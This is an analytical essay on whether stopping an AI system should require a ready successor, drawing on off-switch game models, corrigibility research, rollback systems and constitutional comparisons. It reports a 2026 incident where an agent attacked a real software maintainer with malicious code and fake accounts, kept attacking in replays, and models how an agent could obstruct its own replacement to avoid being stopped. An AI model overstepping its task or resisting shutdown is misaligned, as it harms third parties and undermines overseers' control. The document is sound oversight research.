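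Banks often recognise a duplicate payment by its reference number. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how this can fail with AI agents. After a crash, the deployer restores the agent from a saved copy of its state, and the language model writes a new reference for the same payment. The bank then accepts the repeated payment as a new transaction. A dishonest payee could crash the agent on purpose after being paid, hoping to be paid again. The paper examined 12 major frameworks for building agents and found none that guaranteed an action would take effect exactly once.

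The company can avoid this by having ordinary software assign the reference numbers and keep the record. The record then survives even if the agent stops without warning, and staff don't have to rely on an account from an agent they have just stopped for making mistakes.

### How far rollback can go

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning an agent to an earlier saved state and compensating for anything it has done in the outside world since then. The idea of compensation comes from database research. In a 1987 design called a saga, a long job consists of small steps, each with an action that compensates for it. If the job fails, the software carries out those actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes several systems that apply this to AI agents, including one that prepares the compensating actions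 when it plans the job.

In the payroll run, a full rollback would mean reclaiming 230 salaries. The company can only ask for the money back, and it owes its employees nearly all of it anyway. It would do better to leave the payments in place, correct the tax and pay everyone else. Rollback suits work inside the company's own systems, such as the figures the agent entered in the accounts. For that kind of work, *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory and its working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one.

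Few research systems offer even this much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Reversing an outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion, was rarer still. These figures describe research papers, not commercial payroll software, which may have its own controls.

Some actions cannot be undone, so it helps to check before the agent takes them. POLAR works out in advance which steps would reverse an action and blocks the action if it is too hard to reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a common format for declaring how reversible each of an agent's tools is. These declarations are only reliable if their source is, and the paper notes that a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools warns against trusting labels from unknown suppliers. A payroll department could apply the same idea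 by letting the agent prepare all 400 transfers as a draft for a person to release. Stopping the agent before that release would leave nothing to undo outside the company.

### July 2026: an activity that only had to end

Continuity matters only if somebody needs the work. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several models to break into simulated computer networks. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

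Nobody needed another agent to take over this activity. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. This also cut short any well-behaved runs, but the institute could repeat those later. A strict successor rule would have required the institute to vet another agent first, while Mythos 5 kept working on the maintainer. A defender of the rule could limit it to services people depend on, which would exclude a test like this one, but staff would then have to decide whether the limit applied before they could act.

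The problem took longer to notice than to stop. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the institute had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

After the runs ended, the institute and GitHub, which hosted the software project, still had to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. One agent had posted public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The instructions were in effect a handover record for work that should never have continued. A deployer that stops an agent because it distrusts the agent should close the agent's accounts and keep its notes away from any replacement until somebody has checked them.

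Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nothing could reach the real internet. Each replay started from a summary of the work so far, the kind agents write to keep track of long jobs. The original summary misleadingly described real people as simulated, so the researchers corrected it. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of these replays, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

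Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would usually come in the operator's instructions, not in a summary, so this was not a test of an ordinary stop command. The result is still a good reason to stop a dangerous agent from outside, by cutting off its access to its model and accounts, rather than rely on a written request. In replays with other models, those that did not continue the attack usually left the earlier actions against the maintainer in place, so operators cannot rely on an agent that stops to undo its earlier actions.

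### What the power to stop is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to study when a machine has reason to let a human switch it off. A robot considering one action can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. The human knows *U*, but the robot knows only how likely each value of *U* is.

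Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's three choices then have these average values:

- Acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Letting the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which avoids the loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting a rational, informed human decide is always worth at least as much as the better of the other two choices. It is worth strictly more if the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. The advantage is

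Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

where P is a probability and E an average. The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by always switching off, and the second is the harm it would do by always acting. In the example the terms are 6 and 8, so letting the human decide is worth 6 more than switching off, the better of the other two choices.

This result depends on the robot being uncertain about *U*. A robot that is sure of *U* gains nothing by asking, and if it expects the human to make mistakes, it has a reason to avoid the off switch. But a robot that is too uncertain is less useful, because it makes poor use of what it knows about the human's wishes.

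### Adding the successor rule

Now suppose the human may stop the agent only if a successor exists, which has probability *q*. Count the successor itself as worth 0, the same as switching off. If there is a successor, the human has a free choice, worth 6. If there is none, the agent acts whatever the human thinks, and that is worth −2. The average value is

6*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 8*q* − 2

The value is 5.2 with a 90% chance of a successor and 2 with an even chance. Below *q* = 0.25 it is negative, so it would be better not to start the agent. A defender of the rule could welcome this, because it gives deployers a reason to arrange a successor before they start. But a human who can stop the agent unconditionally gets the full 6 even if no successor exists.

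Counting the successor as worth 0 does not affect the comparison. If the successor did useful work, the human could also bring it in without the rule, so both arrangements would gain equally, and the one with the rule would still be worth 8(1 − *q*) less.

The example also treats a gap in service as harmless. Suppose stopping the agent without a successor causes a loss of 5. An informed human would still stop an action that causes a loss of 20, and the rule would still prevent that, though the loss from the rule would now be 6(1 − *q*). If the gap caused a loss of 25, the human would leave the agent running even without the rule. In this model the rule therefore changes only decisions in which stopping was the better choice. To justify the rule, one has to argue that the people in charge will misjudge the gap or will not care who suffers from it.

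The number *q* must be the chance of finding a successor when the agent is doing harm, which may be lower than at other times. For example, if a payroll agent uses the wrong tax rate because the company's data is out of date, the replacement may make the same mistake and fail its tests.

### When the human is wrong or poorly informed

These results assume that the human knows what the action is worth and chooses correctly, that the robot loses nothing by asking, and that there is only one decision. They also assume that the robot shares the human's goal and can learn more about the action's worth only from the human's choice.

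People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a simpler version of the game in which the human acts rationally with a fixed probability *p*. If the human otherwise makes the wrong choice, letting the human decide in the example is worth 6*p* − 8(1 − *p*). That is better than switching off only if the human is right more than about 57% of the time.

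Human error also provides the best argument for a successor rule. A more reliable agent's action might be worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the agent always acts, the average value is 7. If a human who is right 75% of the time decides whether it acts, the average falls to 6.25, because the human stops too many good actions. A successor rule would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would block any stop for which no successor existed, whether or not the human was right. In this example, having no off switch at all would be better still, but few people would accept that for an agent that can cause serious harm. Giving the human better information would reduce the mistakes without blocking correct stops.

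The human may also choose rationally but know less than the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows only which operating system version the computer runs, and the assistant knows only which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
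|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer. So even an assistant that shares the human's goal can have a reason to act without asking a perfectly rational human.

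If the assistant can tell the human everything it knows, the human can again make every decision without loss. A good handover record similarly lets the payroll manager see which payments have gone through before deciding when to stop. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more, but still partial, information can make it optimal for the AI to defer less often.

### Corrigibility

The robot in the off-switch game accepts being stopped because its goal is to serve the human. But developers may give a system the wrong goal by mistake, and they still need it to accept correction. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists such correction. A corrigible system lets its developers change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs a broken safety measure or at least reports it. If it creates other agents, it preserves the developers'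 ability to shut it down.

An agent with a goal does not accept shutdown by default, because it can rarely achieve the goal after somebody has switched it off. Soares and colleagues study an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected score, using one scoring rule during normal work and another after someone presses a shutdown button. If shutdown scores too low, the agent gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button, and if it scores too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose.

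One proposed solution adjusts the score an agent gets for shutting down, so that it expects the same score whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. The agent then has no reason to sacrifice anything to change the chance of a shutdown. But it also has no reason to make the machines or agents it creates obey the button, if doing so would lower its score even slightly. And it can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck.

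Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the toss. It could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which scores 10, and the adjustment makes a shutdown count as 10 too. The agent would therefore expect 10 instead of 5 with the arm, so it would build it. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no known method met all their requirements.

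Researchers have seen some models resist shutdown or replacement in artificial tests.

### How an incumbent could influence the search for its successor

An agent that tends to keep itself running can do so by making people less willing or less able to stop it. A successor rule also lets it stay on by making sure that no replacement qualifies.

Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its job and 0 if it is stopped first, and the deployer can stop it only when a successor is ready. The deployer will want to stop it with probability 0.4, and a successor will be ready with probability 0.5. The chance of a stop is therefore 0.2, and the agent's expected score is 8. If the agent gives up 1 point to obstruct the search for a successor, the chance that one is ready drops to 0.1. The chance of a stop falls to 0.04, and the expected score rises to 0.96 × 10 − 1 = 8.6. The agent gains by obstructing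 the search for the same reason that an agent in the model of Soares and colleagues gains by preventing a press of the shutdown button. If the deployer could stop the agent without a successor, obstructing the search would only lower the agent's expected score by 1 point.

An agent that has run a company's payroll for two years would have many opportunities to obstruct its own replacement. It might write the requirements for a new system or supply the test cases. It might keep records in a form that only it can use easily, or leave special arrangements for some employees undocumented. But it could do any of these things innocently, and if it warned that the new system mishandles overtime, it could be right. The company would find it hard to tell obstruction from useful expertise.

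The agent's advice can be biased even if it has no goal of survival. In the replays of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers suggest that training may favour models that reach convenient conclusions when this helps them finish a task, but say their evidence for this is indirect. Because a handover would interrupt its work, an agent with the same tendency might conclude that no replacement was ready.

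Asking the agent how it would behave may not reveal the problem either. Mythos 5 often continued the attack even in replays where it told researchers, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. An agent might likewise promise a smooth handover and then obstruct it.

A deployer can reduce the incumbent's influence by having other people write the requirements, choose the test cases and judge the replacement. It can still ask the incumbent for facts that staff can check, such as last month's overtime payments. But staff who have left payroll to an agent for years may no longer know enough to do these things without its help. They are then safer if they can stop the agent, take its records and close its access to the bank before looking for a successor.

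## How stopping an AI system differs from removing an officeholder

Article 67 requires parliament to elect a new chancellor before the old one is removed. A company that stops a suspect AI payroll agent and then looks for a replacement does the reverse. Several differences between AI systems and officeholders support stopping the AI system first. The best argument against this is that people increasingly depend on AI for work they may no longer be able to do themselves.

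### Mandate and term

A German chancellor normally takes office with the votes of a majority of the Bundestag's members, though the president may appoint a candidate with fewer if repeated ballots produce no majority. In May 2025 Friedrich Merz got 310 votes on the first ballot, six short of a majority, and became chancellor after a second ballot that day gave him 325, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wahl und Amtszeit der Bundeskanzler* (2026). The chancellor then has to answer the Bundestag's questions and report to it, as the German Federal Chancellor's *The Federal Chancellor's duties* explains. Under Article 67, the chancellor's opponents in the Bundestag can remove him only by electing a successor with a majority of its members, so the replacement also has a mandate.

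An AI system is not elected and has no mandate. A hospital acquires a scan-sorting model by contract, and it is hard to see why managers who could install it on their own authority should need anything more to remove it. This weakens the argument for a successor rule. A defender of the rule could cite patients' claim to have their scans sorted well, but radiologists can meet that claim.

Elections also limit how long Article 67 can protect a chancellor, whose term ends when a newly elected Bundestag first meets. Angela Merkel governed for 16 years, but the Bundestag had to elect her four times. A model has no fixed term, so under a strict successor rule, a hospital that never found an acceptable replacement would have to keep its model indefinitely, much as the US Energy Department has kept the Campbell coal plant open through successive 90-day orders. Developers usually retire models within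 a few years, but the strict rule would forbid that unless a replacement had passed its tests. This is another reason for any successor rule to have a time limit.

### Work that can wait

The Basic Law forbids removing a chancellor without electing another because the country might otherwise have no government able to act, according to law notes from Goethe University Frankfurt. A state cannot go long without a government, but many tasks people give to AI can wait.

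*Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all had outages on 3 September 2026. According to *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, Claude slowed sharply at 3:23 pm Slovenian time and Anthropic installed a fix at 6:16 pm. ChatGPT had problems from 4:43 pm until 6:55 pm. The magazine remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. Customers could not simply switch to another of the big services that afternoon, so the outages were a fair test of whether they could manage without any of them for a few hours, but much weaker evidence of whether they could manage for a month.

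Single services fail more often. The internet-measurement company Ookla counted the days on which US users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with a service. Across four AI services, the total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of the increase may come from growth in users, who file more complaints as their numbers rise, because Ookla compared each day with the service's median for the whole period.

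A successor rule can forbid a deliberate stop, but it cannot prevent an outage. A hospital that cannot manage for a day without its model is already in danger and needs a fallback, whatever the law says about withdrawing models. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, proposes requiring organisations to maintain a defined minimum service, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. It argues that neither existing continuity law nor AI law imposes this duty. It also calls for the supervising authority to have its own plan for working without the systems it may order stopped. Otherwise, a regulator whose staff did all their analysis with Claude might hesitate to suspend it.

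### When people can no longer take the work back

Handing work back to people assumes that they can still do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that they may lose the knowledge, resources or organisation they would need. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The most discussed evidence of actual loss comes from colonoscopy. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at clinics that had begun to use AI to highlight suspicious growths. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection,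 the study covered only 19 doctors, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better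 after the AI period than before it. The trial was too small to settle the question. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error for the rate after AI use runs from roughly 23%, almost as bad as the Polish result, to about 31%.

Experiments outside medicine have found clearer effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to AI after using it for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic and reading problems did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An unrestricted chatbot raised students' scores in maths practice by 48%, but in a later exam without it, those students scored 17% worse than students who had never used AI. An AI tutor designed to make students work through the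 problems did not cause this drop.

These experiments used short sessions and participants who were still learning, so they cannot show what happens to a radiologist with 20 years' experience. They are more relevant to that radiologist's successors. A hospital could lose a skill without anybody forgetting it, if the people who had it retired and the new staff had always worked with the model.

While the AI is running, managers may not notice that staff have lost skills. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and predictions based on their assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone. A hospital would therefore have to test its staff without the AI to know whether they could take over from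 it.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Staff need those abilities in the first hour after someone switches off a faulty system, so the research on pilots suggests testing staff for them.

Dependence of this kind is the strongest argument for requiring deployers to prepare a replacement, but a much weaker one for forbidding them to stop using a model until they have one. If using the model erodes staff skills, staff become less able to take over with each month it runs during the search for a replacement. The successor rule would then increase the dependence meant to justify it.

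### Partial and temporary stops

A developer can replace a model for only some users or uses, or try a successor for a week and then switch back, whereas a parliament can only remove a chancellor for the whole country and needs another vote to change its mind. OpenAI moved only sensitive conversations off GPT-4o, and the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations before lifting the remaining controls. If the developer has kept the weights, a mistaken stop is also easier to undo than a mistaken change of government, which weakens the argument for requiring a successor first.

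A stop can be hard to limit. Americans also lost access to Fable 5, although the order covered only foreigners. A stop can also become permanent if customers move on, as the Pentagon had by the time Anthropic asked for a rehearing. That harm to the developer is a reason to hear its case promptly, but it doesn't justify requiring a successor before a stop, because those customers have already found a replacement.

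### Political disagreement and technical defects

The Bundestag needs no reason to replace a chancellor. In 1972 the opposition and Willy Brandt's supporters disagreed over whether his eastern treaties were a mistake or a triumph. No test could have settled the question, so it was sensible to make the critics show that they could govern.

A hospital can often determine whether a model has a defect by comparing the model's ranking with the patients' final diagnoses and counting the missed strokes. Once the hospital has found that the model is missing strokes, waiting for a successor means knowingly letting the harm continue. This difference weakens the argument for a successor rule more than any other, because the rule would still require people to wait when they had the best evidence for stopping.

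Many AI systems are removed for reasons other than defects. OpenAI cited low usage when it retired GPT-4o, and the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over contract terms. These cases are more like removing an officeholder, and a transition period usually does little harm when nobody is in danger. But the people who want a system removed also choose how to describe the problem. The Pentagon called Claude a security risk, and a judge later found that the Pentagon had not truly feared sabotage. If a rule requiring a successor made an exception for defects, someone would have to check quickly whether an alleged defect was real.

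### One fault in many places

A chancellor's bad decision has to pass through ministries, and often parliament and the courts, where people can delay or refuse it at each stage. A fault in a model appears at once wherever it is in use.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same model, and each scans ten stroke patients a week. An update makes the model miss an extra 2% of strokes. Together, the hospitals would miss 40 more strokes a week, and 480 more if they have to keep the model for the 12 weeks it takes to test a successor. A single hospital would see only one extra miss every five weeks, so its staff might put it down to chance. Somebody with data from all 200 hospitals could recognise the fault much sooner, and would need the power to act on it.

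*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need to be able to shut down dangerous AI systems quickly. It mainly addresses AI that has escaped human control, a far more extreme case than a faulty hospital model. But it also recommends fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, where AI could set off one failure after another. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, without first finding another exchange to take over.

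The same scale makes a sudden stop more disruptive. If all 200 hospitals switched the model off on one afternoon, they would all need extra radiologists that evening and could not borrow them from each other, as a single hospital with a problem could. Rival suppliers could not serve them all in the same week either. Because harm spreads quickly, there is a case against making any hospital wait to switch the model off, but each hospital then needs a fallback that does not depend on the others.

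### Does AI have negative majorities?

Negative majorities are a problem only where several parties must act together but want different replacements and can have only one of them. The AI cases of 2025 and 2026 did not meet these conditions because one party acted alone in each. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the Commerce Department wrote the letter about Fable 5, and the president told agencies to drop Claude.

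In June, US officials thought Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, and in July some users thought the new ones were too strict. The two groups wanted opposite changes to the model, much as the Social Democrats and the Nationalists wanted opposite changes to the German army in 1926. But Fable's users could not join the government in voting the model down. They could only stop using it, and each could switch to a different model.

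OpenAI, Google and xAI presumably each wanted the Pentagon to replace Claude with their own model, and all three took on more of the work. Customers who disagree about a replacement can buy different products, but under the constructive no-confidence rule a parliament must agree on one successor before it can remove the head of government.

A negative majority is more likely inside an organisation that has to share one system, like the hospital whose doctors, IT department and finance office each want a different replacement for the scan-sorting model. Even there, radiologists can read the scans during the dispute. There is no sign that quarrelling coalitions have brought down AI systems, so the main historical reason for the constructive vote is mostly absent here. A successor rule therefore has to be justified by the danger of a gap in service.

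### When a chancellor or president cannot act

Constitutions handle leaders who die, fall ill or commit crimes through procedures separate from the vote of no confidence, and these procedures do not require agreement on a successor first.

| Situation | Who takes over | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| German chancellor is too ill to work | The minister whom the chancellor has named as deputy | Until the chancellor can work again |
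| German chancellor resigns | Normally the outgoing chancellor as caretaker, if the president asks | Until the Bundestag elects a successor |
| US president declares an inability to serve | The vice president, as acting president | Until the president declares it over |
| US vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to serve | The vice president, immediately, as acting president | Until the president recovers or Congress fails to uphold a disputed declaration |
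| US president dies, resigns or is removed | The vice president, who becomes president | The rest of the term |

Germany's chancellor must choose a minister as standing deputy, partly so that the government can always function, according to *Vertretungsregelungen für das Amt des Bundeskanzlers und des Bundespräsidenten* (2014), by the Bundestag's research service. The deputy takes over when the chancellor is "generally prevented" from working. The rules have gaps, such as when a chancellor falls seriously ill before naming a deputy. No rule covers the choice in that case, and the cabinet makes it. The rules have also had little use. When Merkel went into quarantine in March 2020, DW noted that no chancellor had ever been unable to govern for a significant time.

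Under the US Twenty-Fifth Amendment of 1967, the vice president and cabinet can declare a president unable to serve if the president can't or won't do so. The vice president takes over as soon as the declaration reaches the leaders of Congress (Neale 2018, *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*). If the president disputes it, the vice president and cabinet have four days to repeat the declaration, and Congress then has up to 21 days to decide. The president gets the powers back unless two-thirds of both houses side against the president. The transfer is quick because the country already has a vice president, and any argument about whether it was justified comes afterwards.

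A stroke-detection model that has started to miss strokes is more like a leader who can no longer do the job than one who has lost a majority. If constitutions are a guide, its replacement would be like a deputy, chosen in advance and able to start immediately. For AI systems, this is called a fallback.

Presidents have used the voluntary procedure for short, planned absences. George W. Bush handed over his powers in 2002 and 2007, and Joe Biden in 2021, each time for a medical procedure under anaesthetic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*. An emergency department could use its fallback in a similar way by running one shift a month without its triage system.

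Critics of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment have worried that a vice president and cabinet could, for political reasons, declare a president unable to serve. Its drafters answered that they had not designed the procedure for removing an unpopular or failed president, and they pointed to its checks. Nobody had used the procedure by 2018. People who dislike an AI system could similarly use a claimed defect as a pretext for stopping it. A possible remedy, based on the amendment, is to allow the stop at once and then have somebody else review it by a fixed deadline.

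Misconduct is one reason an incumbent should not always stay on until a successor is chosen. Brandt resigned in May 1974 after a spy scandal in his own office. The president would normally have asked him to carry on as caretaker, but instead asked Brandt's deputy, Walter Scheel, who ran the government for nine days until the Bundestag elected Helmut Schmidt. The research service's *Zur Amtsbeendigung des Bundeskanzlers* (2007) finds that there were good reasons to pass over Brandt, because the affair had probably damaged public trust in him. Three months later, Richard Nixon resigned under threat of impeachment over the Watergate scandal, and Vice President Gerald Ford succeeded him immediately, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1* recounts. Congress could threaten to remove Nixon without first agreeing on Ford's merits. Similarly,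 a company that suspects an AI agent of theft should not have to leave it in charge of payments until another agent is ready.

### If an AI system has interests of its own

Most of these comparisons treat an AI system as a tool. Some people think certain systems may have interests that matter morally, and Anthropic has cited this possibility as one reason for its promises to retired models. If a system does have such interests, stopping it might harm the system as well as its users. People would then need a better reason to stop it, and developers would have more reason to preserve its weights and ask how it would prefer to be retired.

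Even if an AI system had interests, they would not give it a mandate or make its work harder to interrupt. A successor rule would also be an odd way to protect a system for its own sake, because the protection would end as soon as a replacement was ready, as a chancellor's does. A system with ordinary abilities could be switched off at any time, even if it had the same interests as a system protected by its rare abilities.

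A strict successor rule might even harm an AI system with interests. A chancellor can resign, and the president has to accept. According to Robbe's *Geschäftsführende Bundesregierung*, an outgoing chancellor asked to stay as caretaker may also have good reason to refuse, and some lawyers think the deputy should then take over. Under the strict rule, an AI system that wanted to stop would have to keep working until somebody had found and tested its replacement.

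An AI system's interests, if it has any, would not settle what to do when the system is dangerous. A hospital can suspend a surgeon who endangers patients, even though the surgeon has a strong interest in working. That interest entitles the surgeon to a fair hearing, but not to keep working until the hospital has hired a replacement. Suspension might be a smaller loss for an AI system than for a surgeon, since a developer can later run the same weights again. That depends on whether the system has an interest in running continuously or only in being able to run again, and nobody currently knows how to find out.

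## A successor rule for AI, written out and tested on the cases

A successor rule for AI has to specify which kinds of shutdown it covers and how complete the replacement must be. Some choices would keep a dangerous system running for months, while others would do little more than write the industry's current practices into law.

### Four versions of the rule

1. The strict rule: nobody may withdraw or stop an AI system until a vetted successor is ready.
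2. The lapsing suspension: the people responsible for a system may suspend it immediately, but the suspension ends after a set time unless somebody has approved a plan for replacing the system.
3. The fallback rule: every deployer must keep a tested fallback, and anyone with authority over the system may stop it at any time.
4. The notice rule: a developer that retires a model for commercial reasons must give notice and name a replacement. No other stop needs either.

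The strict rule most closely copies Germany's Article 67. The lapsing suspension lets people stop a system before they have a replacement, but puts pressure on them to find one quickly. The notice rule resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic already do by choice, except that a developer would have to list a replacement.

The fallback rule puts the burden on the organisation that depends on the system, no matter who later wants to stop it. EU law already requires something similar of banks. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) proposed similar planning for developers of the most advanced models. They would decide in advance which events should make them withdraw a model and who makes that decision, and they would define fallback options for customers who build on it. The paper points out that a danger may be discovered long after release, when many other systems already contain the model.

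### What waiting, stopping and switching cost

Suppose a hospital finds a defect in its triage system and needs time to vet a successor. Four quantities matter:

- *h*, the daily harm of keeping the system
- *g*, the daily loss with nothing in its place
- *f*, the daily loss under a fallback
- *d*, the number of days needed to vet a successor

Waiting for the successor causes *hd* units of harm, stopping with nothing in place causes *gd*, and switching to the fallback causes *fd*. The unit is invented, and the table uses *g* = 100, *f* = 40 and *d* = 10.

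| Until the successor is ready, the hospital | Minor defect (*h* = 20) | Grave defect (*h* = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the system | 200 | 5,000 |
| Stops it with nothing in its place | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switches to the fallback | 400 | 400 |

With the minor defect, the hospital should keep the system for the ten days, even if it has a fallback. With the grave defect, it should stop at once, even if it has no fallback. In general, it should stop when *h* exceeds the daily loss from stopping, which is 100 without a fallback and 40 with one. A defect that does 70 units of harm a day falls between those two numbers. A hospital without a fallback would be right to keep using that system, knowing that it harms patients, because having no system would be worse.

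A real hospital would struggle to express missed heart attacks and longer queues in one unit. The daily figures would also change over time. For example, nurses sorting patients by hand might speed up in the first week and tire by the fourth.

Ten days is also short. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The waiting time has to include that retraining. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. Over 210 days, the same daily figures would total 105,000 for waiting with a grave defect and 8,400 for the fallback.

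### How often people would have to be wrong

The strict rule could still be worthwhile if people often stopped systems by mistake. A stop is mistaken if the system had only the minor defect, and justified if it had the grave one. Let *M* be the number of mistaken stops for every justified one.

Without a fallback, the strict rule reduces losses by 1,000 − 200 = 800 each time it prevents a mistaken stop, but adds 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 each time it delays a justified one. It therefore reduces total losses only if 800*M* is greater than 4,000, so mistaken stops must be more than 5 times as common as justified ones.

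With a fallback, a mistaken stop does less damage, so preventing one reduces damage by only 400 − 200 = 200. Delaying a justified stop increases damage by 5,000 − 400 = 4,600. The strict rule is better only if 200*M* is greater than 4,600, so mistaken stops must be more than 23 times as common as justified ones.

In general, the condition is

*M* > (*H* − *s*) / (*s* − *h*)

where *H* is the daily harm of the grave defect, *h* that of the minor one, and *s* the daily loss after a stop, which is *g* or *f*. The number of days cancels out, so slow vetting raises the stakes without changing the ratio.

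The figures 5 and 23 are illustrative and depend heavily on the inputs. If the grave defect did 200 units of harm a day instead of 500, they would fall to 1.25 and 8. A defender of the strict rule who thinks most defects are fairly mild could reasonably accept those odds. If the mistaken stops were pure false alarms, with *h* at 0, the figures would be 4 and 11.5. But if the fallback did only 20 units of harm a day, a mistaken stop would add no harm, and no number of mistakes could justify the strict rule.

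A high ratio of mistaken stops to correct ones does not justify the rule when a mistaken stop does almost no harm. The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs in its July 2026 test. Stopping all 122 would have stopped about 11 well-behaved runs for each bad one, well above 5. But the institute could repeat the good runs later, so *g* was close to zero and stopping everything was still plainly right.

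Keeping a fallback ready also costs money, which the table leaves out. In the example, a fallback saves 600 units each time the hospital has to stop a gravely defective system. If that happens once a year, the fallback is worth keeping only if its upkeep costs less than about 1.6 units a day. If vetting takes 90 days instead of ten, the limit rises to almost 15. A fallback also helps during outages, so its value is higher than these figures. Still, a duty to keep one makes sense only where a gap in service would do real damage, so it would not apply to a tool that drafts internal memos.

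### What happens when a suspension lapses

Suppose the suspension lapses after five days, nobody has approved a plan, and the hospital has no fallback. With the grave defect, the hospital loses 500 during the suspension. It then has to switch the faulty system back on, which does another 2,500 of harm before the successor arrives. The total is 3,000, compared with 1,000 if the system had stayed off. With the minor defect, the lapse reduces the total from 1,000 to 600.

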